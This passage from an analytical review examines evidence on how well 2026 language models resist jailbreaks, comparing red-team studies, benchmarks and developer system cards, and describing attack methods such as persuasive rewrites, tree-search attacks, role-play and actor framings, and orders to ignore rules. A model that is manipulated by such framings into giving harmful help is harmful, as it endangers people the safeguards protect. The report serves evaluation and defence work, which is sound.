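The finding that the old prompts became less successful on GPT-3.5 in November 2023 still holds, even though Shen and colleagues' judge did badly in the later test. They judged every snapshot the same way, and the rate for plain questions barely changed while the rate for jailbreaks fell sharply. If the judge had stopped recognising harmful answers from the new snapshot, both rates should have fallen. It could have failed only on answers to jailbreaks, but if the true success rate had still been 50%, it would have had to miss at least four in five successes to report a rate of 10%.

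Judge error is also unlikely to explain why fixed disguises almost never work on Anthropic's 2026 models. Even if Franco's strict five-judge panel caught only 26% of real successes, as StrongREJECT did, the true rates would be about 0.7% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5.

The 2023 and 2026 success rates come from different prompts, questions and judges, so they can't be used to estimate precisely how much role-play jailbreaks have declined since 2022.

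The remaining evidence supports the learned-resistance and blocked-wording views about equally, because it mostly concerns published attacks, which should work less well on newer models under either view. Pal's results fit poorly with the strong form of both. Published jailbreaks raised the success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1.8% to 9.4%. Google had apparently not blocked all the known wording, and a model that recognised harm in any frame should have shown almost no increase.

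## Whether each new model resists better than the one before

New models do not always resist jailbreaks better than the ones they replace. In Franco's tests, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 complied far more often than Fable 5 when an attacker model reworded harmful requests persuasively, although part of the increase may be because the tests used a different attacker model. OpenAI's tests of its own models show little change between spring and summer 2026, then an improvement in September. Almost none of this evidence separates role-play from other ways of disguising a request.

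### Franco's test of three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* used four kinds of attack and 7,826 harmful requests in 55 subcategories, ranging from malware to medical advice. The static attacks were the six fixed disguises, including the DAN-style role-play, and one-shot persuasion, which can use role-play and hypotheticals.

The other two attacks, PAIR and TAP, were adaptive. PAIR rewrote the prompt up to 12 times in each of eight parallel runs. TAP ran a tree search of up to three steps. At each step, the attacker wrote several versions of the prompt, dropped the weak ones and built on the strong ones.

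A scoring model flagged apparent successes during the attacks. The rates below count only those that at least four of Franco's five judges confirmed. None of the judges was an Anthropic model.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 80 of 46,956 (0.17%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 235 of 7,826 (3.00%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.42%) | 597 of 7,826 (7.63%) |
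| PAIR | 333 of 4,346 (7.66%) | 177 of 3,766 (4.70%) | not run |
| Tree search (TAP) | 667 of 7,826 (8.52%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.02%) | 685 of 7,826 (8.75%) |

Only one-shot persuasion and tree search ran in full on all three models. Pooled, these two attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1, so the newest model did worst. The PAIR figures are not a fair comparison because that attack covered 38 subcategories on Opus 4.8 and only 27 on Fable 5.

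The biggest change was in one-shot persuasion, which succeeded 33 times on Fable 5 and 597 times on Fable 5.1. Against Fable 5.1, a single rewrite worked almost as well as a full tree search. Tree search succeeded about equally often on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1, and the difference of 18 successes could easily be chance. Roughly half of the successful tree searches on the two Fable models succeeded at the first step.

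Comparing Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 is a better test of whether an upgrade brings more resistance than comparing Opus 4.8 with Fable 5. Fable 5.1 is the direct successor of Fable 5, but the successor of Opus 4.8 was Opus 5, which Franco did not test. The general decline that Huang and colleagues found across GPT and Llama models does not answer that question.

### Prompts that got no answer

Fable 5 often returned nothing at all. Across the two attacks that all three models faced, Opus 4.8 answered 91.0% of prompts, Fable 5.1 answered 76.4% and Fable 5 only 56.1%. (A refusal in words counts as an answer here.) An empty reply can never count as harmful, so a model that is often silent gets a low success rate however it behaves when it does reply. Franco corrected for this by leaving out the empty replies:

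corrected rate = successes ÷ prompts that got an answer

Tree search had 393 successes against Fable 5, with a corrected rate of 9.74%, so the model must have answered about 393 ÷ 0.0974 ≈ 4,035 of the 7,826 prompts, or 52%. The same calculation for Opus 4.8 gives 667 ÷ 0.1013 ≈ 6,584 answers, or 84%. Opus 4.8 gave many more harmful answers than Fable 5, but it also answered many more prompts.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
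|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search: share of prompts answered | 84% | 52% | 73% |
| Tree search: success rate, all prompts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Tree search: success rate, answered prompts | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion: share of prompts answered | 98% | 61% | 80% |
| Persuasion: success rate, all prompts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Persuasion: success rate, answered prompts | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

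(The shares answered for each attack come from the same back-calculation and are approximate.)

Under tree search, the correction shrinks the gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 from 3.5 percentage points to 0.4, which is small enough to be chance. Fable 5.1 stays about two points above Opus 4.8, a gap too large to be chance. Under one-shot persuasion, the gaps remain after the correction. Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to persuasive prompts nearly 14 times as often as Fable 5, even when only answered prompts are counted.

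Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under tree search comes mostly from declining to engage, while the difference under persuasion is real. The claim about persuasion has better support. The correction removes different prompts for each model, and the prompts Fable 5 did not answer may have been mainly those most likely to succeed. If so, its remaining prompts were easier to resist, and 9.74% understates its vulnerability. The unanswered prompts may equally have been crude attempts that would have failed anyway. Comparing the models only on prompts that all three answered would help, but Franco does not report that comparison.

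For persuasion, this selection problem would have to be very large to change the conclusion. Fable 5 left about 3,000 persuasive prompts unanswered. It would have had to give harmful answers to nearly one in five of those prompts to match the 597 successes against Fable 5.1. Among the prompts it did answer, it gave harmful answers to about one in 145.

An attacker gains nothing from an empty reply, so the uncorrected rate better reflects what attackers can obtain. The corrected rate better shows how the model behaves when it does reply, particularly if a filter caused some of the empty replies.

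### How far to trust the result for Fable 5.1

Franco attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with a version of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B that had its refusals removed. By the time Fable 5.1 came out, a stronger attacker was available, so Franco switched to a similar version of Qwen3.8-27B. A stronger attacker would make Fable 5.1 look weaker than it is compared with the other two models.

Franco argues that this cannot explain the whole increase, because a stronger attacker should help both attacks about equally. Persuasion became many times more successful, while Franco writes, in discussing the study's limits, that the tree-search gap disappears after the correction. But Franco's own table shows a remaining gap, with the corrected rate rising from 9.74% to 12.07%. There is also no strong reason to expect an equal effect, because one-shot persuasion depends entirely on the quality of one rewrite,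 while a tree search gives a weaker attacker several chances to recover. A better attacker should therefore help most with persuasion, where success rose most.

Franco also argues that a stronger attacker would not make a model safer, yet tree-search successes on child-safety requests fell from 76 on Fable 5 to 41 on Fable 5.1. That does suggest the model itself improved. But persuasion successes on the same requests rose from 1 to 34, so the total barely changed, from 77 to 75.

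Franco also points out that the two attackers are close in size and come from the same family. The change of attacker alone is therefore unlikely to have produced an eighteen-fold effect, though it could still have had a large one. Franco considers the direction of the change defensible but its size uncertain, which seems right. Franco has not yet run the new attacker against Fable 5, which would settle the question.

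A smaller change probably had the opposite effect. In the tree search against Fable 5.1, the attacker model also did the first scoring, which a different model had done before. The five judges confirmed 94% of the answers it flagged, compared with 60% of those flagged in the Fable 5 test and 54% in the Opus 4.8 test. A scorer that flags only obvious successes will miss some that the judges would have accepted, so the 8.75% may be too low.

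The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many judges have to agree. These rates pool tree search and persuasion.

| Judges who must call the answer harmful | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 (Franco's rule) | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
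| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 does best under every voting rule. Opus 4.8 does slightly worse than Fable 5.1 if one or two votes are enough, and better if three or more are needed. With a one-vote rule, nearly everything the first scorer flagged counts, so those figures mostly reflect how many answers it flagged. Requiring all five judges to agree gives great weight to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which called only 20% of the flagged answers harmful, while the other four each called 58% to 67% harmful.

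The June 2026 version of *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* covered the same attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 but used a majority vote of three judges. Tree search succeeded 11.51% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 6.10% on Fable 5, while persuasion succeeded 3.67% and 0.54% of the time, respectively. Comparing the June figure for Opus 4.8 with the later figure for Fable 5.1 would suggest that tree search became less successful, falling from 11.51% to 8.75%, but this apparent improvement disappears when the same five judges are used for both models.

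Two gaps in the design limit what the study can show about role-play. Franco reports no baseline rate, even though the requests include medical, legal and financial advice, so readers can't calculate a resilience gap. Franco also doesn't separate the persuasion tactics, so readers can't tell how many of the 597 successes used role-play. Of the three framings that Franco describes as working on Fable 5.1, only the novelist writing a violent scene is fiction. The other two are a researcher studying coercion and a compliance team modelling fraud.

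### Different weaknesses in each model

Each model's average hides large differences between types of harm. Franco pooled the tree search and persuasion attacks and found that Opus 4.8 was weakest on technical requests. Attacks on it succeeded 26.7% of the time for phishing and ransomware and 21.9% for developing software exploits, while both Fable models were at or near zero. Across all cybersecurity requests, attacks succeeded 134 times against Opus 4.8, 4 times against Fable 5 and 17 times against Fable 5.1. A customer worried mainly about hacking would still have been much safer with Fable 5.1 than with Opus 4.8.

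Fable 5.1 was weakest on requests that could plausibly have a professional or creative purpose. The attack success rate was 45.6% for psychological manipulation, 31.7% for white-collar crime and 27.6% for violence or gore. Fable 5 did best overall but was the worst of the three models on misinformation, at 21.7%. These results roughly fit the uneven-progress view, in which the same release brings both gains and losses.

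Some of Fable 5.1's failures are probably less serious than the rates suggest. Franco read a small sample of persuasion successes that all five judges had confirmed. About a fifth began with a refusal or an educational framing, then gave the requested content anyway. One reply declined to help with emotional abuse, then listed the manipulation tactics as things to recognise. Franco counts such replies as jailbreaks. That is fair for another reply in the sample, which set out a complete social-engineering scheme, but a victim might also want to read a list of manipulation tactics.

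### What OpenAI reports about its own models

Developers publish safety test results in system cards, the documents they release with new models. The tests keep changing, which makes it harder to track progress, even though system cards could cover a longer period than any outside study. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company dropped its older jailbreak test, based on StrongREJECT, shortly before launching GPT-5.4. The replacement is harder and uses attackers that adapt over a conversation, so OpenAI's scores from before and after the switch can't be compared directly.

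Even a test with the same name can give different results from one system card to the next. In its April 2026 card, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.981 on simulated mental-health conversations with adversarial users, meaning that 98.1% of its replies followed policy. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 only 0.820 on what appears to be the same test, although the scores for three older models had not changed. The new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.991, which is 17 percentage points above GPT-5.5's July score but only one point above its April score. OpenAI warns that it retests the latest versions of older models and that its policies and graders change.

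OpenAI's results can usefully be compared only within a single system card, where the company runs old and new models on the same test. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator thezvi read OpenAI's jailbreak chart as showing a slight regression from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as similar to GPT-5.5, but called the results "directional rather than definitive" because it was still revising the test.

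The clearest improvement came in September, when GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol in both a static test and an adaptive one, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

The static test was almost bound to favour the new model, because OpenAI used attacker models to write prompts designed to beat its earlier models. Suppose two models are equally robust and each fails on its own random 10% of prompts. If a tester keeps only the prompts that beat the first model, the first model will score 0% and the second about 90%. OpenAI acknowledges that the older models' low scores are expected for this reason. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. This helps show that the new model did not merely learn to resist one attacker's style of prompt, but it does not remove the bias against the older models.

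The adaptive test is better evidence because its attackers were quite different from those used in training, and OpenAI ran it without the filters that protect its products. If the result holds up, some resistance to jailbreaks carries over to unfamiliar attacks, as the learned-resistance view predicts.

OpenAI's score for this test is much stricter than an ordinary success rate. A model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every one of *n* attacks. If each attack had the same independent chance *p* of success, the pass rate would be

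pass rate = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 2%, a model would pass 82% of the time against 10 attacks but only 13% of the time against 100. Halving *p* to 1% would raise the pass rate against 100 attacks to 37%. Small changes in resistance can therefore look large on OpenAI's charts when the number of attacks is high. The scores also cannot be compared with Franco's percentages for this reason. OpenAI does not report separate results for role-play in either test.

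### What Anthropic reports about its own models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 compares five models on the same test, which uses plain harmful requests rather than jailbreaks. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for approved users. The test covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. The rates below are 100% minus the share of harmless responses that Anthropic reports. A system prompt is the instructions a developer places before the conversation, and Claude.ai is Anthropic's consumer product.

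| Model | Harmful responses, no system prompt | Harmful responses, with the Claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 2.91% | not available there |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmful responses to plain requests 2.3 percentage points more often than Fable 5 did. Some of the increase that Franco found may therefore reflect a greater willingness to give borderline help, with or without persuasion, but Franco's increase for one-shot persuasion was larger, at 7.2 points. Anthropic attributes most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 to questions about illegal drugs, where strict grading marked down many responses that discouraged drug use but included practical detail.

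The system prompt removed almost all of the difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Franco's tests did not include production system prompts, so Fable 5.1 may have been more resistant on Claude.ai than in those tests.

Anthropic also runs an adaptive attack on hacking tasks and repeated it on four models for this card. The attacker can send up to 400 requests, see when a safeguard blocks it, and go back to an earlier point to try something else. An automatic check determines whether the attack achieved its goal. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. This result agrees with Franco's low cybersecurity rates for both models, but the test includes Anthropic's filters and provides little evidence about role-play.

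Other recent Anthropic releases show little overall change in how models handle harmful conversations. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 in tests that spread a harmful goal over several messages. It described Sonnet 5 as comparable to Sonnet 4.6, although it had updated one of the sets of test conversations in between.

The most direct evidence on role-play comes from policy experts who read the test conversations for Anthropic and found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that make a harmful request seem legitimate. In tests on violent extremism, Mythos 5.1 was slightly more likely to speak as an extremist character when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. Anthropic had noticed a similar weakness to fictional and role-play framings in Opus 5.

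These observations make Franco's result for persuasion more believable. Anthropic used one model, Claude Opus 4.6, to play the user in these conversations, so a change of attacker is less likely to explain the regression here. But the experts called the difference slight and said the pattern was not pervasive. Anthropic gives no success rate for role-play, so the size of the regression is unknown.

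## How far developers differ in 2026

The leading developers differ widely in how well their models resist jailbreaks. In July 2026, FAR.AI tried the same 1,500 jailbreaks on models from four companies. Hundreds worked reliably on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none did on Anthropic's Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This fits the view that progress has been uneven, but the published results don't separate role-play from other techniques. The best evidence on role-play comes from open-weight models, where it was the most effective kind of attack in the MLCommons benchmark.

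### The same jailbreaks on four companies' models

Timm and colleagues assembled the 1,500 jailbreaks from their 67 building blocks. Twenty-three of the blocks are core strategies that carry the harmful request. The others modify the request, for instance by adding a persona, encoding the text or sending a prepared follow-up message. A program combined blocks at random to make 1,000 of the jailbreaks. One experienced tester chose the combinations for the other 500, favouring techniques that tend to work but not tuning them to any particular model.

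The 360 test requests covered five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were openly malicious, and half were technical requests with little or no legitimate use. To save money, the team tried each jailbreak on eight requests per field, then on 24 more if it worked on at least half of those. If it again worked on at least half, they tried it on the full set of 72 requests in the field. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 (75%).

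| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided ones | Average cost of finding one at random | Plain requests answered at least once in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) | $58 | 15 of 360 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | $278 | 1 of 360 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 | 1 of 360 |
| Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 | 0 of 360 |

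Gemini 3.1 Pro refused plain requests as reliably as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a test without jailbreaks would have missed the difference between them. When the team asked Grok 4.5 to classify the requests, it labelled 359 of the 360 as harmful or blocked them. Evidently, a model that can recognise a harmful request doesn't always refuse it when it comes inside a jailbreak, as Chowdhury and colleagues also found in much smaller models.

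A little expertise raised the share of universal jailbreaks against Gemini 3.1 Pro from 1.8% in the random set to 46.2% in the expert-guided one. Both sets were most successful in the same fields, with a correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of field and vulnerable model, so the tester seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently without finding new kinds.

The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than as real prices. Timm and colleagues also estimated cost in other ways, which changed the dollar amounts but not the ranking. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost for Grok 4.5 at $24 in its weakest field, cyberattacks. But the post overstates the $58 attack by describing it as working in every field. The $58 figure requires success in only one field, and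 random search found no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four models.

Expert-guided search found ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. But in the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more overall on Grok 4.5.

Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks in this test. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had none either, so the test can't measure whether they improved on those models.

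A separate ranking from the security company F5 has the same models at the top and bottom. It shows that models with similar capability can differ widely in their resistance to attack. In July, F5 Labs (2026) found that the average capability scores of the latest flagship models fell between roughly 38% and 53%, while their security scores ranged from 93.08 for Anthropic's Sonnet 5 to 16.25 for Grok 4.3. In August, Fable 5 entered the ranking at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, according to F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open-closed gap* (2026).

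### What a score of zero means

The absence of a universal jailbreak in FAR.AI's test does not show that none exists. If a random sample of 1,000 contains no successes, the true success rate is probably below about 3 in 1,000:

upper limit = −ln(0.05) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.3%

The 0.3% figure is a 95% confidence limit. The building blocks can form more than 100 million combinations. If Fable 5 were vulnerable to 300,000 of them, or 0.3% of 100 million, a sample of 1,000 would still miss them all about one time in 20. The calculation is rough because the team spread its sample evenly over the 23 core strategies instead of drawing from all combinations equally. The 500 expert-guided failures make such a high number less likely.

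The $14,000 figure comes from the same reasoning. If fewer than 3 in 1,000 jailbreaks are universal, an attacker would have to try more than about 330 on average to find one. The team multiplied that number by the cost of testing each one. A larger search that also found nothing would therefore have produced a higher figure.

The judge was also strict. When Timm and colleagues compared it with human labels, it missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures. If these errors fell evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured rate of 75%:

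0.764 × 98.1% + 0.023 × 1.9% ≈ 75%

The judge missed a third of the successes in biology, so even a perfect jailbreak would score only 67% on average if the errors were spread evenly. They can't have been spread quite that evenly, because the team found ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3. But the test probably missed some jailbreaks that would have been nearly as useful to an attacker.

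Judge error is unlikely to explain the zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI. In the same check, people read 200 responses to attacks on two earlier models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. After a second review of the disputed cases, they found no successful jailbreaks.

A more serious limit is that every attack was static. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, although they note that these can be particularly effective against the most resistant models. They describe their standard as a minimum for a secure system, and passing it does not certify a model as safe.

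FAR.AI also did not measure how often these systems refuse harmless requests. Such refusals were the hidden drawback of GPT-3.5's apparent resistance in November 2023. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that accounts for them by combining the refusal rate on harmful requests, which gets more weight, with the answer rate on harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. The first version leaves out subjects where the right response is a matter of judgment, such as manipulation. A novelist and an attacker are also most likely to make similar requests on those subjects.

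### What the tests reveal about role-play

FAR.AI's results don't show whether role-play was among the strongest techniques. Timm and colleagues didn't name the techniques when reporting how each affected the success rate, to avoid helping attackers. Role-play could be among the five that the expert favoured most compared with random selection, which all raised the success rate, or among five others that the expert left out, which made little difference or lowered it.

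Blocking fictional framings alone would have left Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with many other vulnerabilities. The expert-guided set contained 500 jailbreaks, split equally among 23 core strategies (about 22 each). Of the 500 jailbreaks, 385 were universal against Grok 4.5, so at least 18 strategies must have produced a universal jailbreak. The same reasoning gives at least 11 strategies for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

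A Korean newspaper article on FAR.AI describes a role-play jailbreak in which an AI model refused to help with an attack on industrial control systems, then began to help after the user added a short instruction to answer as an actor playing a part (정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ② AI 공격해 더 안전하게 만든다…프런티어 모델 시험하는 FAR.AI*). This is an anecdote about one request, but the method resembles the simple pretending that users tried on ChatGPT in 2022.

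MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, measured role-play separately. Maple and colleagues put 264 harmful questions to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then inside jailbreaks. The questions covered 11 types of harm, from violent crime to defamation, and each attack was a single message.

| Condition | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| Plain questions | 11.08% |
| All scored jailbreaks | 18.65% |
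| Role-play and template jailbreaks | 35.7% |
| Jailbreaks that put the request in a structured format | 32.8% |
| Encodings, direct orders to ignore the rules, and small changes to the text | 12.0% to 14.9%, depending on category |

Role-play and templates raised the rate by about 25 percentage points over plain questions, while the weakest category raised it by about one. Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks work better when they give the model a reason to answer, or a form to fill in, than when they only change how the request looks. Encoded requests may also have failed because some models couldn't read them.

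The 35.7% role-play figure is less reliable than it looks because it probably rests on very few attacks. The benchmark scored only 11 across all its categories. It also used the settings for each attack that had worked best in trials on three other or overlapping models. Its results exclude another category, content framing and deception, because the judge could not score that category's attack properly.

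The judge is a larger concern. On responses that people had labelled, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. It can't have flagged safe responses at that rate throughout the benchmark, because every category would then have shown at least 37.9% unsafe responses, even if all the models had behaved perfectly. It was presumably much more accurate on plain refusals, which may have been rarer in the labelled set. Its errors would then have fallen mostly on ambiguous responses, and Maple and colleagues list narrative answers among the hard cases. Some of role-play's lead could therefore come from harmless stories that the judge flagged as unsafe.

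The jailbreaks of all types had the largest effect on harms that the models usually refused to help with. For violent crimes, the unsafe rate rose from 1.56% (3 of 192 responses) with plain requests to 16.67% with jailbreaks. For weapons that could cause mass casualties, it rose from 3.65% to 17.85%. With jailbreaks, the rates for all 11 types of harm were between about 15% and 23%, although the rates with plain requests ranged from under 2% to over 20%. Much of the extra caution that developers had trained into these models for the worst requests did not carry over to disguised versions.

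### Models that looked safer under attack

The three models with negative resilience gaps were Google's Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had a positive gap of 3.3 points. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smallest models, so it must have averaged roughly zero for the five larger ones.

Maple and colleagues left three explanations open. The least likely in general seems to be that the models failed to understand the attacks, because the smallest models should have had more trouble following a complicated prompt, yet they were the easiest to jailbreak. The other two, judge error and models refusing prompts because they look like jailbreaks, are both plausible.

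The choice of questions may also have contributed. The team had selected questions whose plain wording drew unsafe responses, so any change to that wording, jailbreak or not, might lower the rate. Chance could explain a small negative gap too, since each model answered only 264 plain questions. At a rate of 11%, that gives a margin of error of about four percentage points.

A model with a negative gap can still be easy to jailbreak. In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reported that low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every field. One public jailbreak, written for the model's predecessor, worked unchanged. DeepSeek had apparently not blocked even known wording, although the blocked-wording view assumes that developers do at least that.

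The two results on DeepSeek-V4-Pro are compatible because they measure different things. MLCommons averaged results across 11 attacks, most of which had little effect on any model, whereas an attacker can ignore the ones that fail and keep using the one that works.

Google's models show a similar contrast. Gemma 4 31B became slightly safer under the MLCommons attacks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had 231 universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's expert-guided set. The tests used different attacks and types of harm, so they don't establish that Gemma is more resistant. These results show that judging a developer by one model or one benchmark would be risky.

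The MLCommons results are also not evidence of progress since the previous benchmark, because MLCommons changed the models, questions, attacks and judge. The average gap for text models was 19.8 points in version 0.5, from October 2025, and 7.57 in version 1.0. The newer average is low largely because it includes several large models with small or negative gaps. The gap for the three small models, about 21 points, is close to the old average.

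### One success and a universal jailbreak

Individual jailbreakers often announce that they have broken a new model. In June 2026, Pliny the Liberator, the pseudonym of one of the best known, claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. The claim does not conflict with FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreaks a month later, because a jailbreak can work on some requests without being universal. For example, a prompt that worked on one of the 72 requests in a field would have a success rate of 1.4%, far below the 75% threshold. Fable 5 did fail on some requests in Franco's tests, where adaptive attacks got harmful answers about 5% of the time.

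In its launch post, FAR.AI calls a universal jailbreak a "reusable key" and contrasts it with a lucky one-off. Xander Davies, whose team tests safeguards with leading AI companies, makes the same distinction in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, where the concern is harmful projects that require many exchanges with a model. Without retrying, someone who needs answers to 20 different questions would get about 15 using a jailbreak that works 75% of the time, but only about one using a jailbreak that works 5% of the time.

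A single successful jailbreak can still be dangerous. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It obtained a feasible plan for a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid from each in under 12 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). The GAO's public summary does not identify which product gave which plan. The tests predate Fable 5's release, but they show that products from all four companies, including the two that did best in FAR.AI's test, could fail seriously at least once.

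Persistence also matters. In a public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists success rates from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts at the lower rate were independent, someone who made 500 of them would still have a 78% chance of at least one success:

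1 − (1 − 0.003)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from failures and reuse what works. About three quarters of the participants never broke any model, while the other 1,179 averaged more than 130 successes each. A model with a low attack success rate per attempt may therefore resist casual users well but still be vulnerable to skilled ones.

Gray Swan also has results for newer models than those on FAR.AI's July list. In its test of jailbreaks seeking help with chemical weapons, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9% and 6.2%. OpenAI still had the lower rates, but most attempts failed against both companies' models. These results can't be compared with FAR.AI's to measure how much Google improved on Gemini 3.1 Pro, because FAR.AI counted universal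 jailbreaks and Gray Swan counted single attempts. Gray Swan's published rates, from both its contest and its tests, also don't separate role-play from other methods.

### Whether progress means no jailbreaks or costlier ones

Fable 5's safety became a political dispute within days of its release on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past its safeguards, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. The government imposed export restrictions the same day. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* explains that these barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off every user.

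The White House then reportedly demanded that Anthropic block all jailbreaks. According to Myle's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks*, security researchers replied that this was technically impossible and that such a standard would stop companies from releasing any leading model. The alternatives Myle describes are controlling who can use the most dangerous capabilities and recording how people use them.

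Experts also disputed whether the reported bypass was a serious failure. The security researcher Katie Moussouris told The Atlantic that IT experts had asked Fable 5 to help find and patch bugs (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model refused one version of the request and accepted another, and some manual work followed. Moussouris called this "the model working as intended" for defence. eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* reports that several security leaders asked the government in a letter to reverse the restrictions, arguing that the same jailbreak worked on other models. None of these accounts describes the bypass as role-play.

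The government's concern was reasonable, because Anthropic had released Fable 5 as a model capable of advanced cybersecurity work, and one successful answer may be enough to cause harm. If other models had the same weakness, that was a reason to examine them too, not only a reason to leave Fable 5 alone.

But a standard of no jailbreaks would make it impossible to recognise progress. Davies reports that the team eventually broke every leading model it tested, although dedicated engineering had made this much harder. All of those models fail the White House's standard equally, while FAR.AI's standard rates two models with universal jailbreaks that cost $58 and $278 to find as much less secure than two on which a similar search would probably cost more than $14,000.

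Cost is the more useful of the two measures, but it doesn't determine how much resistance is enough. That depends partly on the attacker, since a teenager might give up long before spending $14,000, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could easily afford it. It also depends on what the jailbreak provides. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed grading jailbreaks by the capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the proposal to the system security teams use to rate software flaws. Under the proposal, a story that gets one vague answer from a model would rate far below a reusable prompt that gets working instructions for a weapon.

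FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, about a month after the shutdown, and Anthropic may have strengthened its safeguards in the meantime. Even so, Fable 5, which the government had restricted over a jailbreak, was one of the two most resistant models in the test. Grok 4.5, released in the same period, was the least resistant.

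## Whether the gains come from training or from filters

Filters account for much of the resistance to jailbreaks on the most dangerous topics in Anthropic's products. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model refused 14% of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons without filters and more than 95% with them. Training also helps, but there is less evidence on how much, and little of it concerns role-play on leading models.

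Training changes the model itself, so any resistance it produces remains wherever the model is used. A filter protects only the product that includes it, on the topics its developer chose, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without one. Because developers can improve a filter without retraining the model, role-play jailbreaks could become much less successful against a product while the underlying model stayed as vulnerable as before.

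Outside testers usually can't tell whether a model resists jailbreaks because of its training or its filters. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but they reached every closed model through its company's developer interface (API), so that result reflects training and filters together. They also note that models are generally harder to jailbreak at higher reasoning settings. That could be because the model has more opportunity to notice the trick, or because a separate monitor has more reasoning to check.

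### Filters that read the answer

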